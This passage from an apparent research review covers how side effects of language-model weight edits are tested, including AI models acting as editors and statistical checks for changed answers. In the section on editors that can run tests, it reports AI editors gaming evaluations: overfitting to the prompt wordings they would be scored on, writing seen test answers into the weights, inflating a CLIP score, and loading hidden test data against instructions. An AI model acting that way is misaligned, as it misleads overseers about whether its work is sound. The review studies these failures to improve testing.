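ROME can ruin a model within a few dozen edits, so the drift might come from general damage to the model. Pope and colleagues don't report perplexity or any benchmark of general abilities for the edited model, so their results can't settle this. There are some signs of damage. Locality on neighbouring facts averaged only 0.80 over the ten edits, and one of the themes is that the edited model loops, contradicts itself and wanders off the subject far more often than the original.

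Other evidence suggests that the model was still largely intact. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" barely moved, which would be surprising in a broken model. Li and colleagues also found that Llama 2 was nearly undamaged after 20 ROME edits, although other models broke sooner.

General damage also can't easily explain why the model drifted to Albania in particular. It could explain the looping, and perhaps the ethical drift too, since a model that produces loosely related text will sometimes endorse something harmful. The base Llama 3 model has no chat training and tends to ramble even before editing.

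Control edits could distinguish between these explanations. A tester would edit the same ten subjects but give them different answers, such as Lyon and 1790. If the drift to Albania disappeared but the looping and ethical drift remained, the Albania drift would depend on the content of the edits, while the other two effects would come from editing itself.

### Probing around a fact without written prompts

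Even a collection of 23,679 prompts covers very little of what a user might type. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gaps with artificial inputs. Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, changes these numbers directly.

1. Take a prompt from CounterFact and look up the embeddings of its tokens.
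2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, of the relation or of the whole prompt. The noise for each number comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3.
3. Feed the same noisy embeddings to the unedited and the edited model.
4. Compare the two models' internal states at the last token by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

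Making three noisy versions of each of the 2,000 prompts gives 6,000 test points without human labelling. Liu and colleagues also compute the same similarity on 5,000 ordinary CounterFact prompts that are related to the facts but have no single right answer. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 rounds of editing, with similarities multiplied by 100.

| Method | CounterFact: old versus new | Similarity at noisy points | Similarity on ordinary prompts |
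|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| AlphaEdit with EVK-Align | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

Liu and colleagues found that methods with edit success above 90 score well below 90 on EVK-Bench, and conclude that ordinary benchmarks may overestimate how robust these methods are. But EVK-Bench scores are cosine similarities, which can't be compared directly with success rates. A similarity of 0.83 doesn't mean a 17% failure rate, and Liu and colleagues don't report how far the similarity can fall before the model gives a different answer.

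It's also unclear what the noisy points represent. No sequence of tokens has these embeddings, so the model was never trained on such inputs. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues used this kind of noise to stop a model from recalling a fact. Whether noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 changes the input slightly or prevents recall depends on how large a model's embeddings normally are, yet the benchmark uses the same value for all three models tested. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model still recalled the fact at the noisy points, which would help show how disruptive the noise was.

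They show that the noisy points lie in different regions from CounterFact's neighbouring prompts on a two-dimensional map of the inputs, and they take this as a sign of broader coverage. But we would expect the same result if the points were unlike any real prompt.

The Llama 3 results give another reason to doubt the artificial test. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the internal states changed more on ordinary prompts than at the noisy points, so the test understated the shift that real text produced. This could happen if the noise dominates the final state in both the original and edited models, because the two states would then look alike whatever the edit did. MEMIT also did slightly better than AlphaEdit at the noisy points, while AlphaEdit did better in both tests with real prompts.

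Some of the change at these points may be desirable. If the prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of" and the noise affects only the words after "Louvre", the model computes the same key for the museum as before. A successful edit should therefore take effect, but EVK-Bench would count the resulting change as drift.

The best evidence that the points are relevant to real inputs comes from EVK-Align, an addition to existing editing methods. While the editor searches for the new value, EVK-Align penalises the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at a noisy version of the edit prompt. This raised AlphaEdit's old-versus-new score on real neighbouring prompts from 77.2 to 80.0 on Llama 3, and by about two points on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Part of the gain may come from weaker edits, because generalisation fell by about one point on all three models. In a separate comparison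 on Llama 3, less noise worked better, with a score of 80.3 at a noise level of 0.1 and 77.7 at 0.5.

So protecting the model at artificial points close to a prompt seems to protect real answers a little, but a shift at such a point still isn't evidence of a wrong answer to a real prompt. A tester could use EVK-Bench to choose which of a thousand edits to examine first, then look for real prompts that the model now answers wrongly. This would work if the edits with the largest shifts also change the most real answers, but Liu and colleagues report only averages, which don't show whether they do.

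### Training a model to describe its own changes

The changed weights contain everything that an edit did, but they are hard to interpret. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, that trains a model to interpret them.

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each with a different known change.
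2. Train a single LoRA adapter so that any of these copies answers a question about its own change correctly when the adapter is attached.
3. Attach the adapter to a fine-tuned copy that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

In the first experiment, each copy had learned to mention a particular topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. One copy brought up the NBA, the American basketball league, only after "Your SEP code is 432". Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others by asking what topic they had learned. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the real topic. With Qwen3 4B, the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, because the copies behaved normally without the code.

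Pope's procedure would miss this kind of change unless one of its prompts happened to contain the code. The adapter also did well when a different, unfamiliar trigger hid the topic. In a second experiment, each copy learned from 100 news stories based on a single headline, and a new adapter recovered the headlines with an average score of 4.22.

However, neither adapter worked well on the other's task. The adapter trained to report topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained to report headlines scored 1.22 on topics, both close to the model's score without any adapter. An adapter that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret codes got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that identifying the input that triggers a behaviour may be harder than naming the behaviour.

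None of the main experiments used ROME or a similar editor. Some of the copies differed from the original by a rank-one change, as a ROME edit does, but nearly every weight matrix was changed this way, whereas ROME changes only one. A more basic problem is that the adapter is trained to report the intended change, and a tester already knows that the edit was meant to put the Louvre in Rome. Training it to report side effects would require thousands of edits whose side effects were already known. At present the method would be more useful to someone who receives a modified model and wants to know what its maker did to it.

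### Comparing internal states

Researchers can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that occur in only one of the models are candidates for what changed. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers have used crosscoders to study what chat training does to a model and to look for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Only the backdoor results can be checked against a known right answer. Chat training and planted backdoors are both larger changes than an edit to one fact.

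The paper's own method, the Activation Difference Lens, is simpler. It runs both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, takes the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, and averages the differences at each position across the samples. It then finds the words each average most resembles. Researchers also add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model writes.

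The test cases were 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, whose training was known. For one that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista with a text on cake-baking methods. GPT-5, acting as an investigator, was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training with these results as when it could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

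The traces seem to come from something all the training samples share. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them. Diff Interpretation Tuning's high scores may also depend partly on similarly strong traces, since Goel and colleagues trained each of their headline models on 100 versions of the same story.

Of the 33 models, 20 had learned false facts, which makes them similar to edited models, but they learned them by training on synthetic documents. None of the listed models came from ROME or a similar editor. A single edit is not made from a collection of samples with a common theme, and a perfectly clean one would leave the activations on unrelated text almost unchanged. A readable trace of the city of Rome in the activations at the start of a web page about gardening would therefore be a side effect. In the fine-tuned models, removing the average activation difference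 improved performance on unrelated text, so the traces did some harm.

The Llama 3 model that drifted towards Albania after ten ROME edits would be a good first test of the method, because Pope and colleagues have already described how its text changed. The method could still miss a side effect that appears only in certain contexts, such as a wrong birthplace for Obama after a mention of the Louvre, because such an effect would barely change the average over 10,000 unrelated texts.

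## How are edits to behaviour checked, including those written by another AI model?

An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome has obvious neighbours to test, such as the Eiffel Tower's city and the name of the Louvre's architect. An edit that stops a model from repeating itself has no such list. The tester has to decide which outputs count as the unwanted behaviour and which only resemble it, as in these examples:

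| Behaviour to remove | What should change | What looks similar but should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition | Reasoning that returns to the same step until the model runs out of space | The chorus of a song, or a table with identical rows |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | Agreeing with a user who is wrong | Agreeing with a user who is right |
| Reciting memorised text | Continuing a novel word for word | Using the same words in other sentences |

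Without tests for the right-hand column, a crude edit can look like a success. For example, a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test in which every user is wrong.

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) edit a model's sycophancy. They fine-tune one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other. Adding or subtracting this difference makes the original model more or less sycophantic. The difference can also contain anything else that separates the two sets of training examples, such as how blunt or how long the answers are. Fierro and Roger call their tests for side effects limited.

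### Suppressing memorised text

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a more thorough set of checks in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a preprint about stopping a model from reciting a known 20-token passage when given the preceding text. Unlike unlearning, this edit only has to prevent the recitation.

Teacher forcing suggested 6,831 candidate passages that OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, might reproduce. When the model instead continued from its own output, it reproduced only 634 of them closely enough to count.

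A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of many neurons. Neuron i contributes aᵢvᵢ, where the activation aᵢ depends on the prompt and the output vector vᵢ is part of the weights. Output vector editing changes vᵢ for a few neurons so that they push down a chosen token of the passage. If the columns of a matrix U convert internal states into token scores, and uₜ is the column for the token to suppress, the change is

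Δv = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹uₜ

where δ is the requested change in the neuron's effect on that token's score. This is the least-squares solution to changing one score and keeping all the others, and (UUᵀ)⁻¹ does the same job as C⁻¹ in ROME.

The solution is never exact, because a vector of a few thousand numbers controls the scores of tens of thousands of tokens. The edit achieves only the fraction uₜᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹uₜ of the requested change. Averaged over the vocabulary, this fraction equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of tokens, or 0.08 with 4,000 dimensions and 50,000 tokens. Hakimi and colleagues therefore get very uneven results from the same rule. They request a reversal 20 times as large as the neuron's original effect, but the edit doesn't reverse the effect if the fraction is below 1/21.

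The edit also affects any other text that activates the neuron. In one of the paper's examples, the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, the word after "that a" is "single". Suppressing "single" there might also suppress it in a hotel's list of single and double rooms.

Hakimi and colleagues look for this with *same-target controls*, which are other contexts where the unedited model correctly predicts the token that the edit suppresses. They also measure KL divergence on random contexts, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and scores on three benchmarks. The table compares two versions of their method with REVS, an earlier method that makes about 376 vector changes per passage. Each edit starts from the original weights.

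| Method | Still recited in the most probable output | Still recited in any of 21 outputs | Same-target controls damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, up to 5 changes | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 changes | 1.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 12.6% | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Scores on the broad benchmarks barely reflected this damage. With five changes per passage, they moved by less than 0.4 points, although the edit had disrupted about one in five of the controls. Measured success also depended on how the test was designed. REVS looked slightly better than the five-change version when the model produced one output, but worse when it produced 21 using different sampling methods.

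In a second experiment, they applied the same 100 edits one after another in three different orders. The unedited model's perplexity was 16.6.

| Method | Average rise after 50 edits | Average rise after 100 edits | Smallest and largest rise after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 changes | 1.3 | 52.9 | 1.5 and 107.7 |
| Up to 20 changes | 3.2 | 255.2 | 8.1 and 747.4 |
| REVS | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 and 2.6 |

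The average rise of 255 is not close to the rise in any of the three runs. Two of the rises were 8.1 and 747.4, so the third must have been about 10. All three runs used the same passages in different orders, but one order ruined the model while the other two did moderate damage. A team that tests only one order could approve a list of edits that breaks the model when someone applies it in another order.

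Hakimi and colleagues say that their tests can't establish that an edit is local in general. The controls include only predictions that were right before the edit, and 240 of the 634 passages had already been used to develop the method. Their test also compares wording, so it would miss the same private information in a paraphrase. On the other three models they tried, REVS suppressed more of the recitation.

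### An AI model as the editor

In *weight-space programming*, one language model inspects another network's weights and rewrites them without gradient training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in November 2026 in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. The follow-up studies are all recent preprints, and other teams have had little time to repeat their results.

Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python session containing Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this thinking mode, the small model usually repeats phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches its output limit. Astra could run the model 50 times. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93%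 to 33%.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, examined the edited weights. Astra had changed 64 columns of a feed-forward matrix in each of two layers, and on those columns the change was almost exactly

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where u is a single direction of length 1. Whatever the 64 neurons wrote along u before, they now write −5 times as much. They had written 40% to 56% more along this direction in looping text than in finished text, so the edit acts most strongly when the model is looping.

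The edit seems to have added little mathematical skill. The unedited model scored 41.0% on the same problems with thinking switched off, so its low starting score was mostly due to unfinished answers.

Syed also trained his own edit, changing 139,750 weights by ordinary gradient descent. He tested both edits on other tasks, including GSM8K's school maths problems and HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With thinking on, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the limit in Takehi's test.

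| Test | Unedited | Astra's edit | Syed's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, thinking on | 27.4% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| GSM8K, thinking on | 13.6% | 21.5% | 56.1% |
| HumanEval, thinking off | 34.1% | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K, thinking off | 55.5% | 57.3% | 54.9% |
| MATH-500, thinking off | 41.0% | 37.2% | 40.4% |

The last three rows are the closest to a locality test, because both edits target loops in the thinking mode. In that mode, Astra's edit lost 19 of the 500 maths problems and Syed's lost eight programming problems. Neither loss is statistically clear (p = 0.07 and 0.15), but a larger test might confirm them. On GSM8K with thinking on, Syed also counted how many answers his edit corrected (605) and how many it broke (44), which the net gain alone would not show.

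*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Takehi and colleagues also found that instruction-following improved. Together with Syed's results, the evidence on this edit covers maths, programming and instruction-following, but not factual recall, refusals of harmful requests, long conversations or text that ought to repeat, such as a song's chorus.

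Syed's controls suggest that even an edit to 0.016% of the weights could change more than the intended behaviour. Training 1,398 randomly placed weights barely helped, with a score of 16.3% on MATH-500 compared with 15.4% for the unedited model at the shorter limit. Training 139,750 randomly placed weights gave 43.4%, about the same as training carefully chosen ones. An edit of roughly that size can therefore change this behaviour from almost anywhere in the network, and might change others too.

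### Scoring repairs and damage together

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, propose a benchmark for AI editors with 42 tasks, including reading networks, repairing them and writing them from scratch. Each edit gets a score between 0 and 1:

S = S⁺ · exp(−αD) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1E)

S⁺ is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and D is the drop on other benchmarks such as MMLU. The last two factors each lower the score by up to 10%, one for a large edit and the other for heavy computation. Marasini and colleagues set α to −ln(0.8)/0.1, or about 2.23, so a drop of 10% on the other benchmarks multiplies the score by 0.8.

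A single number makes it easy to rank editors, but someone must decide how much damage to accept for a repair. A 30% drop in the model's general ability multiplies the score by 0.8³, or 0.51, so an edit that fully repairs a fault but causes that drop scores slightly higher than a harmless edit that repairs half the fault. Most developers would probably prefer the harmless edit, since they can try again.

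The results on repairs were weak. On the 13 repair tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.57 on nine of them but skipped the four about reasoning loops, the kind of fault that Astra had repaired. Opus scored above zero on three of those four, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other two models on none.

Marasini and colleagues conclude that AI editors can't yet repair language models without damaging other abilities. But they publish only the combined scores, so readers can't tell how often an edit failed and how often it worked but did damage. Some runs also scored zero because an automatic audit flagged possible rule-breaking. The audit flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs across all the tasks, and no human has reviewed the flagged cases.

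Scores for success and side effects are easier to interpret when they are kept separate. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) had AI editors correct image classifiers, for example by moving one bird species to another class. Each editor received a few images whose labels should change and 64 whose labels should stay the same. Ropinski and Kranz measured success and side effects on new images and tracked accuracy on the full test set.

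The first change in a session lowered accuracy the most, by about 10 points with Opus and 5 to 10 with Astra. Later changes reversed much of this loss, but the final networks were still 3 to 4 points less accurate than the originals. Training the networks in advance to be easier to edit raised the main score (success minus side effects) from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus, but did not remove the loss of accuracy.

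Ropinski and Kranz say that existing work on weight-space programming judged edits only by their effect on the target behaviour. That is slightly too strong if Takehi and colleagues also tested instruction-following, but testing one other ability, which happened to improve, is much less thorough than searching systematically for damage.

### Repairing a fault that the tester planted

It is hard to say what a repair to a model's behaviour should leave unchanged unless the tester caused the fault. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, damaged five small language models in a known way and asked an AI editor to repair them. Because the original model's output is the right one for every prompt, the tester can check the repaired model against it, and can also measure how far the repaired weights are from the original ones.

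These two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a column of the original weights is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0). The editor's main tool removes everything along the damaged direction, including the original 1, which leaves (0, 2). A test of the repaired behaviour may not reveal this loss, because the 1 could matter only for other prompts.

The main task was to complete sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold". On Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy was 76.6% before the damage, zero after it and 76.6% after the repair. To see what else had changed, Bolla and colleagues measured the KL divergence on 50 factual prompts and the prediction error on 32 technical sentences. They describe both tests as small and say they can't establish that the model kept its abilities in general. A planted fault could support a much broader check with little effort, since comparing the repaired model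 with the original needs no labelled answers.

### Writing a task into the weights

Perplexity can also miss side effects that appear only in prompts of a certain format. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), AI editors received 16 examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite. They had to change Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it did the task without examples in the prompt.

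When Claude Fable 5.1 finished an edit, the edited model averaged 88.5% on new items, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model with the examples in its prompt. Skianis and Likas checked for side effects using perplexity, a set of science questions and an *interference test*, which measures how well the edited model can still learn the other tasks from examples.

Edits by Fable and Opus left perplexity and the science scores unchanged. Edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon also usually left perplexity almost unchanged, but they lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 13 points on average. This is probably because many of the edits add a neuron that responds to the prompt's format, "Input:" followed by "Output:", and then pushes the model towards the new task. In the 23 working edits of this kind that Skianis and Likas measured, the main neuron's median activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on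 the other tasks in the same format and 0.00 on ordinary text, so perplexity on Wikipedia text can't detect the neuron's effect on those other tasks.

Larger edits were more likely to cause general damage. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, while 5 of the 14 that changed over 10 million did. But some of Gemini's edits that interfered with other tasks changed fewer than 5,000 weights, so a small edit still needs an interference test.

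### When the editor can run the tests

ROME computes its update from a formula, without using the locality questions. An AI editor can try a change, check the score and revise, which often helps. On Qwen2.5, the first repair Bolla's editor proposed averaged 54.2% over three planted faults. The spread of the results implies that it fixed two of them and scored only about 9% on the third. After testing alternatives on 32 practice questions, the editor averaged 76.6%. An ordinary search program with the same number of tries did just as well on that model, so the benefit came mainly from the feedback.

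When an editor chooses an edit because it scores well on a test, that score is no longer independent evidence that the edit is sound. Skianis and Likas saw this when they changed the wording of their prompts. The score for Fable's edits fell to 13% when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, while the unedited model, given examples, still scored 89%. They then showed Astra four wordings and told it that it would be scored on them. The average score for its edits on those four rose from 32% to 78%, but on five other wordings they scored only 20.9%.

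They also let Gemini see the test inputs without the answers. Gemini supplied the answers and wrote them into the weights, so the edited models scored 100% on every task. On new items, the edited models scored 7% for opposites, 17% for capital cities and zero for French translation. The model edited to add 7 to a number also got every new item right, but its perplexity had risen from 17 to 752,686. New examples of the target task show whether the model has learned it, but they can miss severe damage to its other abilities.

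The editor may also improve the measure without improving the behaviour. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI models write programs that edit an image generator, for example so that a request for "a cat" produces a green cat. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored whether each image was closer to the new description than to the old one. A second AI model checked that the subject was still there and that the image matched the description.

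After Astra saw the scores of its first edits and rewrote its programs, the CLIP score rose by 6.2 points, while the share of images that passed the second check fell by 9.7 points. Some images had turned green and no longer showed the cat. Opus's rewritten programs raised CLIP by 17.6 points and left the second check almost unchanged. The search already included a penalty for losing the subject, but CLIP computed that penalty too. Using a different version of CLIP for the final score didn't solve the problem. The comparison for Astra was exploratory and covered 24 edits. Five other AI evaluators agreed on the direction of the fall in a sample of 144 images, but the result was less clear when they judged only whether the change appeared on the subject.

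Telling an AI editor not to look at a test isn't enough to keep the test hidden. Skianis and Likas audited their sessions and found that six had loaded the Wikipedia text used for the perplexity test. Gemini had written its own copy of the model's computation, which let it try edits without using up its allowance of 50 runs. In a separate experiment, an editor with public weights read the task definitions and rebuilt the test set, so Skianis and Likas discarded that run and blocked access to the files.

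The editor's own explanation can't replace a hidden test either. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no way to run them. The model found real patterns in the last layer but often invented their meaning. It described a network that classified satellite photos with 99.6% accuracy as one trained on animals. Ahmed tested reading rather than editing, and used a different model from Astra. Still, an editor that misreads a network could find, by trial and error, a change that raises the score, then describe its effect wrongly.

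An editor trying to reduce sycophancy could develop the edit on prompts from users who are wrong about science. The hidden test could then use prompts from people asking about their business plans, including some who are right, with human readers judging the answers.

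## What does a clean set of test results prove?

Suppose a team edits a model so that it says the Louvre is in Rome, then asks it 1,000 questions that the edit should not affect, and every answer matches the unedited model's. The edit may still have side effects, but they probably occur on fewer than about 0.3% of similar questions.

### How many clean prompts are enough?

The figure of 0.3% comes from the *rule of three*. Let p be the share of prompts whose answers the edit changes. A random prompt shows no change with probability 1 − p, so n independent prompts all show no change with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

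(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below that.

The rule is common in medicine, where n is the number of patients who took a drug and did not have a certain side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who wrote about it in 1983, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975.

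With 1,000 clean prompts, up to 0.3% of answers may have changed, or 3,000 in a million. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 clean prompts. If it finds a single changed answer among n prompts, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 470,000 prompts instead.

The rule applies only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts. If 1% of users' questions are about the Louvre and none of the test questions are, the edit could change 1% of the answers users see and still pass every test.

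The bound also holds only if the prompts are independent. A thousand prompts might be 100 questions, each worded in ten ways. If the answers to all ten wordings of a question tend to change together, the test has only about 100 independent prompts, and the bound is 3%.

Finally, the tester has to notice every change. When researchers report that a drug had no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly they looked. If a tester's comparison catches only half of the changed answers, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

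### Changes that cancel out

Many reports give only the average score before and after an edit. Suppose the results for 1,000 questions are these:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model right | 760 | 40 |
| Unedited model wrong | 40 | 160 |

Both models score 80%, but 80 answers have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A *flip* is a test item whose answer differs between the two models. These 80 flips are 8% of the items. The total may be higher, because the models may have given different wrong answers to some of the 160 items they both got wrong.

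In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory, with the original models. Accuracy usually stayed within two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the rate of changed answers on MMLU by 43%.

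A disturbance can correct as many answers as it breaks, even though a four-choice question has three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If 5% of the right answers change, 30 become wrong. If 15% of the 400 wrong answers change and half of those switch to the right option, 30 become right, and the score stays the same.

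Perplexity can miss changes because it depends only on the average log-probability. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and another's rises from 0.25 to 0.5, perplexity stays the same. The KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions still rises above zero, because it is never negative at any token, so changes on different tokens can't cancel.

Right answers that become wrong usually matter most to users. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all test items that go from right to wrong, which is 4% in the example above. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured it when replacing one fine-tuned BERT model, an early language model, with another. On a test of recognising paraphrases, they changed only the random seed used in fine-tuning. Average accuracy stayed at 86.03%, but 4.17% of the items went from right to wrong.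 *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides instead by the number of items the old model got right, which would give 5% in the example above, so published rates are not always comparable.

Neither Dutta's team nor Xie's studied weight edits. An edit to one fact could cause far fewer flips than compression, and those flips might not cancel out. The studies still show that a stable average is weak evidence of stable answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found 145 published comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong ones became right.

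### Testing for a drop in accuracy

When an edited model scores lower than the original, the drop may be due to chance. A *paired test* checks for this by comparing the two models' answers to the same questions. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't show which model is better, so the test counts only those where one model was right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong after the edit, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the edit made the model neither better nor worse, each of these changes is equally likely to go in either direction.

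Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the edited model gets 60 wrong that it previously got right and 40 right that it previously got wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If each of these 100 changes were equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 60 being for the worse would be 0.028, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. A tester who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would get a probability of about 0.14 and probably dismiss the drop.

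*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, the exact one-sided McNemar test, to compressed models. On about 25,000 questions, the test detected a 0.79-point fall in Llama 3.1 8B's score (p = 0.00002).

Testers can save time by dropping questions whose answers rarely flip. In one study of compression, researchers ran the model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always or never got right. This nearly halved one benchmark while keeping most of the later flips. The method works for compression because compression disturbs a model somewhat as noise does. It is riskier for edits, because an edit can overturn an answer that the model gave confidently in every run.

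In the earlier example, where b and c are both 40, the paired test correctly finds nothing, because it measures whether the model got worse on average, not whether it changed. Kübler and colleagues argue that testing for an average decline is better, since one compressed Llama model flipped on 8.7% of items with no loss of accuracy. But an edit is supposed to leave unrelated answers alone, so any flips it causes in them are side effects, even if they cancel out.

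### Comparing the unedited model with itself

Some flips have nothing to do with the edit. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. That order can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ. This can happen even when the program always picks the most probable token.

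The rate of flips between two runs of the same model is the *noise floor*. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured it with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 3,380 questions. He also tested storing the model's record of earlier tokens with 8 bits per number, which changes the computation. He then repeated both tests with *batch-invariant* software, which always adds numbers in the same order. The table shows the share of items that flipped in correctness and the share whose text differed at all.

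| Change | Usual software: correctness | Usual software: text | Batch-invariant: correctness | Batch-invariant: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | 1.4% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Send the requests in another order | 1.7% | 29.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use 8-bit storage | 3.4% | 54.2% | 3.9% | 58.2% |

With the usual software, a tester who grades 1,000 answers should expect about 14 flips just from restarting the program, so 15 flips in an edited model are not unusual. This noise also makes a result with no flips almost impossible, so the rule of three is of little use. With batch-invariant software, the noise floor was zero, and 3,380 identical answers put the rate of changes below 0.09%. The unedited model ran about 4% slower in this mode.

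Batch-invariant software lets a tester attribute every difference to the edit, but not every difference matters. A ROME edit changes nearly every entry of a matrix slightly, so on prompts unrelated to the edited fact, it can probably change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The tester still has to read a sample of the changed answers to see whether they are worse.

Without batch-invariant software, one repeat run is not enough to estimate the noise. Any two of Rane's three runs of the same model differed on 25 to 62 items. When he used the two most similar runs to estimate the noise, his test flagged the third run as different, although the model had not changed. He recommends at least three runs, including some with the requests in a different order.

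The noise floor also varies between models. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that one model's floor rose as its weights were stored with fewer bits, but a second model did not follow this pattern. The paper concludes that each version of a model needs its own repeat run, so by that reasoning a tester should rerun the edited model as well as the original. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the noise can vanish by accident at certain input sizes, so a tester who uses only 512-token prompts may measure a floor of zero that doesn't hold for other lengths.

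### Running many tests

Running many benchmarks risks false alarms in the same way as testing many hypotheses, as Pope and colleagues did. If an edit did no harm, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 on 20 independent benchmarks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and stricter than the one they used, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here.

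Stricter thresholds also make it easier to miss real damage. The drop from 80% to 78% (p = 0.028) would not be significant after correcting for 20 benchmarks. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety with a strict correction than without one.

Kübler and colleagues offer two ways to combine results from several benchmarks. Pooling all the flips into one test works best if the model has become slightly worse at everything. If it has lost only one ability, the other benchmarks dilute the drop, so it is better to take the benchmark with the most significant drop and calculate how often chance would produce one that large. A tester should run both tests, because an edit can damage one ability much more than others, as the results on maths and everyday reasoning showed.

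### "No significant difference" is not evidence of equivalence

Failing to find a significant difference is not evidence of equivalence, as Bolla and colleagues point out in their study of AI repairs. A small test can miss a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a tester uses 100 questions, of which five go from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The p-value is 0.36, so the difference is not significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 6.6.

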